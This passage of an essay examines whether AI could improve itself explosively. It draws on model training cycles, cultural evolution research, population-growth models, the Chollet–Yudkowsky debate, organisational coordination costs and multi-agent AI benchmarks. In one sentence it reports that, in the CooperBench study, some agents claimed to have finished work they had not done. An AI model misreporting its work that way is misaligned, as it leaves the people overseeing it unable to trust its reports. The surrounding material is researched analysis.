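A copy of a finished AI model retains everything the original learned, so it needs no retraining. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is one terabyte, which a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. The developer then needs only enough chips to run the copies. Brains made by Bowden's "usual method" need 20 years of schooling.

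This also removes most of the burden of knowledge. One training run can cover mathematics, biology and programming together, and every copy of the model then has all three. A model may still be weak in some subjects, but it does not have to give up one field to have time for another. A student has to read one book at a time, but as human knowledge grows, a developer can use more chips to train a model on more text in parallel.

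But an exact copy is no better than the original, and a better model takes longer to produce. The developer first prepares data and tries out designs on small models. The main training run often begins with random weights, so the new model must learn from scratch how sentences work. Post-training and testing follow. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on up to 16,384 chips at a time, which would take about 11 weeks even if all of those chips ran without a break. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months improving and testing it before releasing it in March 2023.

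A new model still inherits far more than a child does. Its developer can reuse the previous model's data, code and tests, and have the older model write examples or grade answers. Sometimes the developer continues training the old weights. When a computer can check success with little computation, even training from scratch can be quick. AlphaGo Zero, as MIRI points out, needed only three days of playing itself to learn to beat professionals, whereas a talented child who had to rediscover Go alone would not beat one.

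Companies now release models much more often than the length of this process might suggest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November, Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, about two to five months apart. These gaps are not the same as the generation time, because a company can prepare several models at once and some releases are further training of an existing model. A village may similarly have a birth every week, though its children take years to grow up. But a company's researchers can use a new model before its release, so its improvements may start to help with the next model before then.

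AI can shorten some parts of the cycle more than others. It already writes training code, prepares data, finds faults and runs tests. Suppose a cycle takes two months of preparation, three of training and one of testing. If AI makes preparation ten times as fast and testing twice as fast, the total falls from 6 months to 3.7. If preparation and testing took no time at all, the cycle would still last three months.

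Shortening the training run itself requires more efficient algorithms or more computing power. If training becomes three times as efficient, a three-month run could finish in one month, but developers often use the gain to train a more capable model instead. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because each update to the weights depends on the one before. Testing can also be hard to speed up. An automatic test may finish overnight, but finding out whether a model behaves well over a month of work can take a month.

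Changes to the harness avoid most of this wait. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced nearly six new agents a day that way. Changes to the weights go deeper, but they usually have to wait for more training.

Even if a new generation of AI arrived only every six months, there would be 50 generations in the 25 years that humans take for one. How much this matters depends on the size of each improvement. If every generation were 10 per cent better at research than the last, the fiftieth would be about 117 times as good as the starting point. At 1 per cent per generation, it would be about 1.6 times as good. In both cases the growth rate stays constant, so short generations make progress faster but do not by themselves make the growth rate rise.

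## Culture as slow collective self-improvement

People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, with brains that have hardly changed. Most of the difference comes from what they learn from one another. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Derex and Mesoudi describe it as a kind of problem-solving that a whole population carries out over many lifetimes, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*.

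The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that the work took seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and that a small mistake could spoil the arrow. Someone who had never seen such an arrow would be very unlikely to work out the procedure alone. A Fuegian hunter learned it from others and might improve a step or two.

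On this view, much of human intelligence belongs to the group. A hunter with an ordinary mind and good teachers makes better arrows than a genius who starts from nothing. Ted Chiang pointed out that culture can grow by supplying better tools for thinking. It can also shrink, because an unwritten technique survives only if someone in each generation learns it.

### Skill and the number of learners

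The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a simple model of when a skill accumulates and when it drains away. Imagine a community in which *N* people learn to make fishing nets:

1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the best net-maker of the old one.
2. Copying is imperfect. The most common result is worse than the original by an amount *a*, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
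3. Learners make different mistakes and guesses, so their results vary by an amount *b*. A few are lucky and end up better than the person they copied.
4. The best of them becomes the one whom the next generation copies.

The average skill then changes in each generation by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of *N* people is typically about *b* × ln *N* above the average, so copying her would raise everyone by that much if copying were perfect. Imperfect copying then takes away *a*. The 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich assumed for the results. Lucky results stray further than unlucky ones, which puts the average slightly above the most common result.

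Suppose *a* is seven times as large as *b*. The gains and losses balance when ln *N* is 7 − 0.577, or 6.423, which makes *N* about 620. Each generation is on average worse than the last if there are fewer learners than this, and better if there are more. A community of 4,000 learners would gain about 1.9 times *b* per generation, while one of 100 would lose about 1.8 times *b*.

The threshold rises steeply with difficulty. If *a* is five times *b*, about 83 learners are enough, but if *a* is eight times *b*, the community needs about 1,670. A community that shrank from 4,000 learners to 800 would therefore lose the harder skill but keep improving the easier one.

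Variation among learners helps in this model because without it there would be no lucky results to copy. If everyone made the same mistake, even a huge population would get worse. The gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from 1,000 learners to a million adds no more than going from one to 1,000.

### Did Tasmania lose its skills?

Henrich designed the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that about 800 people at a time could have been learning a given skill, leaving out children and older adults and assuming that men and women did different work.

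The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Some of the difference seems to exist because the Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Meanwhile the stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits a model in which easy skills can improve while hard ones disappear.

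Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the Fuegians to argue that the missing tools would have been useful in Tasmania's cool, wet climate. The Fuegians lived somewhere at least as cold and hunted similar animals, and they used bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many Fuegians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. Bone points, they write, are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one was easy: break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder. If isolation had cost them their most difficult skills, bone points should not have been the ones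 to go. (The two sides disagree even about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts.)

They object to the model because people in small societies do not all copy the most skilled person. Children often learn from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or copy whatever most people do, larger groups are no more skilled than smaller ones.

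Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that occasionally copying the best person is enough. If learners copy the best person a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, the change per generation is a tenth as large, but the threshold stays the same. They also think that people usually learn from their parents first and from experts later. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most of their skills from a parent, but the researchers also found that young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters.

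The field data are harder to interpret. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for complex tools, such as a risky food supply. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the members of each group, but should have counted everyone who shares knowledge, including neighbours who trade or visit. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because unmeasured contacts could explain almost any failed prediction.

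Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose skills. A clearer example of loss comes from Tonga, where a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition disappeared after Europeans arrived. People have since begun to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum. This shows that a community can lose a valuable skill, but not that Tonga lost this one because it had too few weavers.

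### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown contacts, because the researchers decide who sees whose work. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes how Maxime Derex and his team put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video showing how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew his own version on a computer, which scored it by how much food it would catch. He did this 15 times, seeing his teammates' designs and scores after each round. Most students began with a design worse than the one in the video. By the end, the groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the video's design, with little difference between the two sizes.

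Even this result is disputed. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

Other researchers have passed a skill down a chain of people. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment with complex knots in which each generation had either one learner who could learn from one person, or five learners who could learn from five. The chains of five became much more successful. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with 543 students who made paper planes. When each student saw one plane from the previous generation, flights became 1.2 metres longer over eight generations. When each saw two, the gain was 0.2 metres, and when each saw four, flights became slightly shorter.

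The difference may come from whether learners could ignore bad examples. Derex's students saw everyone's scores and could pick a design to copy, whereas the plane-makers had to look at every plane, including the poor ones. They tended to copy planes that flew well, but the more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that they had too much to hold in working memory.

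A group can also share too much. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which people could either refine a technology or combine two that had developed separately. Groups whose members were all in close contact settled on similar solutions and had less to combine, so they innovated more slowly than groups with fewer connections. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, likewise found that large, partly connected groups did best, producing virtual objects more complex than anything a person working alone could make in the same time.

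### From people to ideas to more people

The world's population grew faster and faster for most of the last 12,000 years, which suggests that culture's gains fed back into further gains. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with a loop:

1. More people have more ideas. An idea can help everyone, however many people already use it, so each inventor in a large population benefits more people.
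2. Better technology produces more food.
3. In a poor society, people use the extra food to raise more children, until the average person is about as poor as before.
4. The larger population has still more ideas.

If each person has new ideas at a constant rate, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Population follows technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size:

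growth rate of *P* = *c* × *P*

where *P* is the population and *c* is a constant. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the last, so the equation reaches infinity in finite time, as in the strict definition of an intelligence explosion.

The table shows how long the population would have taken to double at each period's average growth rate. The first row uses figures from Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (1999). The other rows use Kremer's estimates, as the economist Bradford De Long gives them in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth.

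| Period | World population, in millions | Doubling time, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 3.3 to 4 | 58,000 |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 2,500 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 570 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 140 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 90 |

The acceleration was uneven. Growth slowed sharply in the first millennium AD, and in these figures the population was the same in 400 as in 200. Over the whole period, though, the doubling time fell by a factor of several hundred.

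A growing population might have had other causes, so Kremer also compared places that had lost contact with one another. After the last ice age, the sea separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The lands that began with more people later had better technology and faster population growth, as the loop predicts. But there are only a few such cases, and they differed in climate, crops and animals. Henrich also uses Tasmania, so it cannot count as separate evidence for both arguments.

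### Why the loop weakened

World population grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and now grows by less than 1 per cent. As societies became richer, people had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output no longer produced extra people, which broke the third step of the loop.

A change in how the number of researchers responds to output can explain why growth first accelerated and then became steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. The number of researchers kept rising, but it no longer responded to output as it once had. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that if ideas also get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth steady.

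This is one of the better explanations of what limits human self-improvement. Civilisation had a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate, but it lost much of its strength when people stopped turning wealth into more children. It was slow even before that, because each new inventor took about 20 years to grow up.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman asked what would happen if the older pattern continued. His later paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), fits an equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BC. In the fitted equation, gross world product almost inevitably explodes to infinity, and the median year for this is 2047. Forecasters more often expect growth to settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

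Roodman's equation predicts growth from the size of the world economy alone, with no separate term for birth rates. It therefore shows where the long trend would lead, but not that the trend's cause still operates. Roodman (2026) concludes more modestly that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

The ancient numbers are also very uncertain. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces several standard estimates back to the same few sources. Angus Maddison, whose data many economists use, drew heavily on a 1978 book by McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. De Long built his estimates of world output partly on Kremer's population figures. When two of these series agree, one may be partly based on the other. De Long warned that agreement with other authorities does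 not make his figures correct.

Historians' guesses may also make history look more regular than it was. Most of the observations in Roodman's data lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what his fitted equation predicts. If the random shocks in the equation were realistic, only about a fifth should land there. Historians could produce such a pattern by filling the gaps between a few known dates with smooth curves.

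Large errors in the early population estimates would not change the conclusion that growth accelerated. If the population in 10,000 BC was 2 million or 8 million, instead of 4 million, average growth from then until 1750 would still have been between 0.03 and 0.06 per cent a year, compared with more than 1.5 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. It is much harder to tell from the data whether growth followed Kremer's smooth curve or jumped a few times, for example with the arrival of farming and industry.

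### Chollet's argument from civilisation

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes at length, uses human history as evidence about AI:

1. Billions of people have lived, and none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. People solve hard problems only with the help of books, mathematics, computers and one another. Most of human intelligence is therefore in civilisation.
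3. Civilisation uses its knowledge and tools to make better ones, so it is already a recursively self-improving system.
4. Its progress has nevertheless been roughly linear, because improving one part of a system turns other parts into bottlenecks.
5. AI will be one more part of civilisation, and progress will continue at about the same pace.

Linear progress means the same amount of progress in every decade. Chollet's example is physics, which he thinks advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he adds that the growing number of scientific papers measures the resources science uses, not how much it discovers.

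Step 4 depends on how one measures progress. If a chess player's rating rises by 50 points every year, the rating grows linearly. But each 50 points multiplies the player's odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.33, so the odds grow exponentially. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so calling its progress linear is partly a judgement about which discoveries matter most.

Linear progress also would not rule out feedback. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a machine that improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. If its intelligence rose from 1,000 to a million, it would improve only twice as fast, so the process would be recursive but barely faster than linear.

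### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in a reply that MIRI published. Chollet had written that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially by improving itself. Yudkowsky says that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes this. His example answers the general claim, because the economy is a complex system with many possible bottlenecks and its growth has compounded for centuries.

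The argument from economic growth works less well against the claim about science, because an economy can grow by adding workers and machines even if each decade brings no more insight than the last. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI, but he gives no evidence that they are the main cause. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with both of them. He thinks science has accelerated, since physics helps people build better computers and computers help them do physics.

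Chollet argues that our surroundings, more than our brains, now limit what we can do, and that even the most intelligent people have not solved the world's major problems. Yudkowsky also replies that the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no human could reach the Moon. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as people, so a different kind of brain can evidently do far more with similar surroundings.

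This refutes the idea that the best existing minds show how much any mind could do, but it doesn't show that a better brain brings quick results by itself. People have had roughly modern brains for perhaps 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they made stone tools. Much of their advantage over chimpanzees comes from their ability to learn from one another, which is close to Chollet's point.

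Crivello defends the importance of individuals in a different way. Albert Einstein discovered special relativity while working in a patent office. Many professors had more time, books and colleagues than he did, so something about his mind must have mattered. But Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Discoveries like these seem to need both an unusual mind and a culture that has already developed most of the necessary ideas.

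Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero. People have played Go for thousands of years, and each generation of professionals has studied the games of earlier ones. An earlier program, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and taught itself:

1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. The program uses these suggestions to search ahead, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
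3. It plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search found and predicts the actual winner.
5. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats.

The program played about 4.9 million games in its three days of training, which would take a person 2,700 years at five games a day. One system quickly overtook knowledge that a culture had accumulated slowly, which disproves any general rule that a single agent cannot get far beyond what civilisation has achieved on the same problem.

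Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a similar system could not overtake people at reasoning or science. But Go has fixed rules, a computer can play a game in moments, and the winner is always clear. Like other kinds of self-training, the method should work best where software can check the answers.

### Culture among AI systems

AI developers do not have to repeat the growth of human culture. In a few months of training on a huge body of human writing, a language model takes in much of what people needed thousands of years to discover. Chollet is right that such a model depends on civilisation, but it does not have to improve at civilisation's pace, any more than a student has to spend 2,000 years learning geometry. Because of this dependence, the first gains from reading come easily, but going beyond human knowledge requires new discoveries.

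The loop Kremer described could also become strong again. Richer societies chose to have fewer children, but a richer AI company can buy more chips and run more copies of its models. Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies and doubles its computing power every year. After ten years it could run about 100 million, if each copy still needed the same amount of computing. The human population has never doubled in less than about 35 years. Davidson considers whether AI could restart the old acceleration and make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. AI workers would not take years to grow up, but adding more of them would require chip factories and power stations.

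Counting copies of a model exaggerates how many different thinkers there are. In Henrich's formula, an exact copy has no copying loss, so *a* is zero. A model that only one company has cannot lose its skill the way Tongan weavers did, as long as someone keeps the file. But exact copying also produces no variation, so *b* is zero and skill never rises, however many copies there are, unless variation comes from somewhere else. Copies can produce it by working on different problems or making some choices at random, but they will still tend to share the same blind spots.

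AI agents that edit their own code already build on one another's work. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in an archive, much as groups in the human experiments maintained several approaches and did better as a result.

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor came closer to human science. They gave AI research agents a shared server for posting papers and reading earlier ones, and had them look for better ways of getting a fixed language model to solve mathematics problems. The model initially got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. A single group of agents that could read its own earlier papers raised this to 78.2 per cent, and agents without earlier papers improved it less.

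So the agents accumulated useful knowledge, but adding more agents helped only a little. Three groups that shared their papers reached 79.8 per cent. This may be partly because the agents could change only how the model approached a problem, not its weights.

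## Coordination costs in organisations and in groups of AI agents

Firms, laboratories and states can replace their members and rewrite their own rules, so the difficulty of editing a brain does not explain why none has advanced far ahead of the rest of the world.

Coordination costs are the time and quality lost because people working together must communicate, agree and check one another's work. Leaders who would lose power sometimes block reforms, but coordination costs also affect the many firms whose owners would welcome any change that raised profits.

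### Channels and layers

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible communication channels, one for each pair. Ten people have 45 channels, and 100 people have 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time talking with each colleague. In a group of ten, this takes up 4.5 hours of each person's week. In a group of 40 it takes 19.5 hours, which leaves the whole group with 820 hours for other work, about the most a group of any size could have. A group of 60 has only 630 hours left, and a group of 81 has none.

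Real groups do better than the formula predicts because most pairs of people have little to discuss. The formula matters most when parts of a job depend heavily on one another. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, used it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them.

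Organisations reduce the number of channels by adding layers. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 45 channels inside each team and 45 between the leaders. That makes 495 in total, a tenth of the 4,950 needed for everyone to talk to everyone else. But information is lost, because a leader cannot pass on everything that ten people know, and people further up cannot ask about details they have never heard of. If each summary keeps 80 per cent of what the recipient needs, about 41 per cent is left after four summaries.

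Layers also cause delays. In *The Windows Shutdown Crapfest*, Moishe Lettvin (2006) describes working on the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. By his count, 43 people had a say in it, including several layers of managers. His code took one to three months to pass through the layers of Microsoft's system for combining everyone's work, and longer to reach the other teams. The discussion went on for about a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code.

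### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part. The team, which Microsoft called the World, had a day to vote on each move. Four young players published recommendations, and team members argued about them on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Intelligence does not simply add up, or 50,000 people would easily have beaten one. Chess is hard to divide because the value of a move depends on all the replies to it, so people who have studied different replies must combine their results before anyone can choose well. In the vote, someone who had glanced at the board counted as much as someone who had analysed it all night.

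The game is nevertheless evidence that groups can think well. The World played far better than almost any of its members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Much of the credit belongs to one of the four advisers, the 15-year-old Irina Krush. She worked with the strongest analysts on the forum, organised their findings into a record, and wrote recommendations that the voters followed for most of the game. Late in the game, one of her recommendations did not appear in time for the vote, and the World chose a move that hastened its defeat.

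This suggests that the World team depended more on a few good organisers than on its size. But it is only one game, and several things besides teamwork affected the result. Members could use chess programs, and Kasparov could read their plans on the forum.

### Why good practice spreads badly

An organisation does not have to invent every improvement, because it can copy others. In practice, even profitable methods can take decades to spread.

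The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1984), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, argue that success makes organisations hard to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability requires stable routines, which are hard to change, so organisations with a lot of inertia tend to survive. Reorganising is also dangerous, because staff must learn new roles and rebuild their working relationships, as they would in a new firm.

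Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett's *Resetting the Clock* (1993) found some support for this in the history of about a thousand Finnish newspapers. A major change raised a newspaper's risk of closing, and the added risk faded with time. The changes may not have caused the closures, since a newspaper in trouble has more reason to try something new.

An experiment at large textile firms near Mumbai gives better evidence about why firms miss profitable improvements (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013, *Does Management Matter?*). Consultants spent a month at each of 20 factories, diagnosing problems and recommending changes. At 14 of them, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help managers adopt 38 ordinary practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking the yarn in the storeroom. Many factories in rich countries had used these practices for decades.

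Productivity in the 14 factories rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the other six. The researchers estimated that each factory gained about $300,000 a year in profit, more than the consultants would normally have charged for the whole project.

The owners had failed to adopt these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. They had never heard of some of them, and wrongly believed that others would not be profitable. For example, an owner whose cloth was as good as his neighbours' saw no reason to record defects. Competition did not correct these mistakes, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and new firms struggled to borrow money. Well-run firms did not take over the market either, because owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a factory. The number of male relatives available predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management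 did.

For a follow-up, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), the researchers returned to the factories in 2017. The improved factories were still ahead but had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had left, and directors had been too busy to keep the practices going. The practices had spread to other factories with the same owners, but hardly at all to rival firms.

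The experiment covered only 17 firms in one industry, and practices may spread faster where competition is stronger. But it shows that a group of people can leave a 17 per cent gain unused for years even when they have no shortage of ideas. Adopting the practices was a one-off gain, though, because a factory with a tidy storeroom is not much better at finding the next improvement.

States are under even less pressure to copy good practice. There are only about 200 of them, and badly run ones rarely disappear. A government also cannot test two constitutions on copies of the same country.

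### Douglas Engelbart's tools

In blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until it can outcompete firms in most industries. Hanson thought the closest real example was the team of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer.

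Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers for "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". He expected small improvements in basic abilities to have large effects, because people build their complicated skills out of simple ones. Michael Nielsen (2015), in notes on the 1962 paper, gives the example of a writing program that keeps research notes and the draft side by side, a small convenience that affects every stage of writing a book.

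Engelbart's team built tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years before most people had seen a computer. But it never got far ahead of the rest of the world in anything else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson says that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubts that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. On this view, a small team working in private will always run short of small insights.

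Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the gains fed back too weakly or, in terms of his nuclear reactor, that *k* was far below 1. Suppose Engelbart expected better editing software to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with a typewriter. The real gain would then be 2 per cent. Most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the software did not do. The team also depended on chips, programs and ideas from outside. If it produced only 1 per cent of the progress it used, becoming 50 per cent more productive would speed up that progress by only 0.5 per cent.

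Both explanations could be true, and the loss of funding might have stopped the team anyway. To distinguish between them, researchers could give some programmers the tools of 1970 and others the finished tools of today, with all their small insights included, and compare how quickly each group improves its own tools. The difference should be large if Hanson's explanation is right and smaller if Yudkowsky's is, as long as people still do the hard thinking.

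Another test would be to give a small, isolated team a tool that does much of the thinking. It would support Hanson if the team still stalled without a large community of users, and Yudkowsky if the team pulled ahead. AI companies come close to running this test, but they also have many customers, so their progress doesn't clearly show which explanation is right.

### Copying a whole organisation

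A company that runs thousands of copies of one AI model hardly has the Indian owners' problem. When its engineers find a better way of working, they can add it to the instructions that all the copies receive, and the method isn't lost when a manager leaves. The company can also run the experiment that a government cannot run on its constitution, by duplicating a whole team of agents, changing how one version is organised, and giving both versions the same tasks.

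Copying gives agents the same skills but does not keep them informed about one another's work. After an hour working on different parts of a program, two copies know different things and must exchange messages, as human colleagues do. The formula for the number of communication channels therefore applies to them too.

Being able to search for a better organisation also does not guarantee that one exists. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team made up of a planner, an executor that took the actions, and a critic. A program repeatedly rewrote their instructions and kept the versions that did best. It ended up with detailed instructions for the executor and none for the other two. The team completed 76.9 per cent of simulated household tasks, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single agent optimised the same way, a difference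 that could easily be due to chance. The team also called the model 1.8 times as often. All the agents used the same small model, which may not have been capable enough to play three distinct roles.

### One agent or several?

Many early reports of successful AI teams compared them unfairly with single agents. Five agents discussing a question use much more computation than one agent answering it once. The single agent could use that extra computation to think for longer, or to answer five times and take the most common answer.

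*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports results from an earlier study that compared debate with simpler methods. On average, a model that answered once was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and five copies that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A simple vote among the five copies' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Across nine studies, teams averaged 4.2 percentage points below single agents that had several attempts or a matched budget.

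Discussion can lower accuracy because agents talk one another out of correct answers. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, examined 371 mathematics problems that one kind of team had discussed. In 36 cases the first answer was right and the final one was wrong, while the reverse happened 6 times. They also tested six ways of organising a team on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1. One kind of team beat a single agent by 3 percentage points, and the other five did worse than a single agent by 2 to 9 points.

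There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a theorem called the data processing inequality:

1. One agent has all the information that bears on a question.
2. It writes a message for a second agent, using only that information.
3. The message cannot tell the second agent more about the answer than the first agent's information already did, and it may leave something out.
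4. So an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with the original information as with the message.

The theorem also applies to a report that passes up through a firm. Tran and Kiela tested models on questions that required combining several facts, and limited how much each system could write while thinking. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every limit except one that was too low for useful reasoning.

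Step 1 fails for large jobs, because no person and no current model can keep everything about a big project in view. A model may also overlook facts in a long text it has read. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in such cases. Even for short questions, the evidence is mixed. *PACE* reports that debate did 1.5 percentage points worse than voting on a benchmark of difficult exam questions. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate did 1.3 points better on the same benchmark with a comparable amount of computing.

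The kind of task makes a much bigger difference. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in which the agents worked separately, had a manager, talked to one another directly, or had a manager and also talked directly. The study covered nine models and 260 combinations of model, team and task. Single agents got extra rounds of work to make up for working alone. The table compares each kind of team's success rate with a single agent's.

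| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% higher | 57% higher |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 9% higher | 35% lower |
| Office tasks | 63% | 6% higher | 11% lower |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 2% higher | 19% lower |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 2% lower | 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 39% lower | 70% lower |

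Using a team of agents instead of a single agent had an average effect close to zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another read the news, and neither had to wait. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although every agent could see both at once. Teams tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

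Software development lies between these extremes, since programmers can work separately but must fit their work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and could message the other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. On a smaller set of tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four.

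The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits to the same lines but did not significantly raise the agents' success rate. One pair agreed exactly who would edit which lines, but never discussed what values the code should use. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures, the most common cause was that an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner would not follow it. In other cases, an agent said it had finished something it had not done.

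Better organisation can remove much of this cost. *Relic* (2026) tests a new system for organising agents on 47 tasks of the same kind, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every role. One agent working alone completed 26, and two agents with the original set-up completed 13. Since the model was the same, the halving came from how the pair worked together. Two agents organised by the new system completed 28, only slightly more than the single agent.

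### Very large teams

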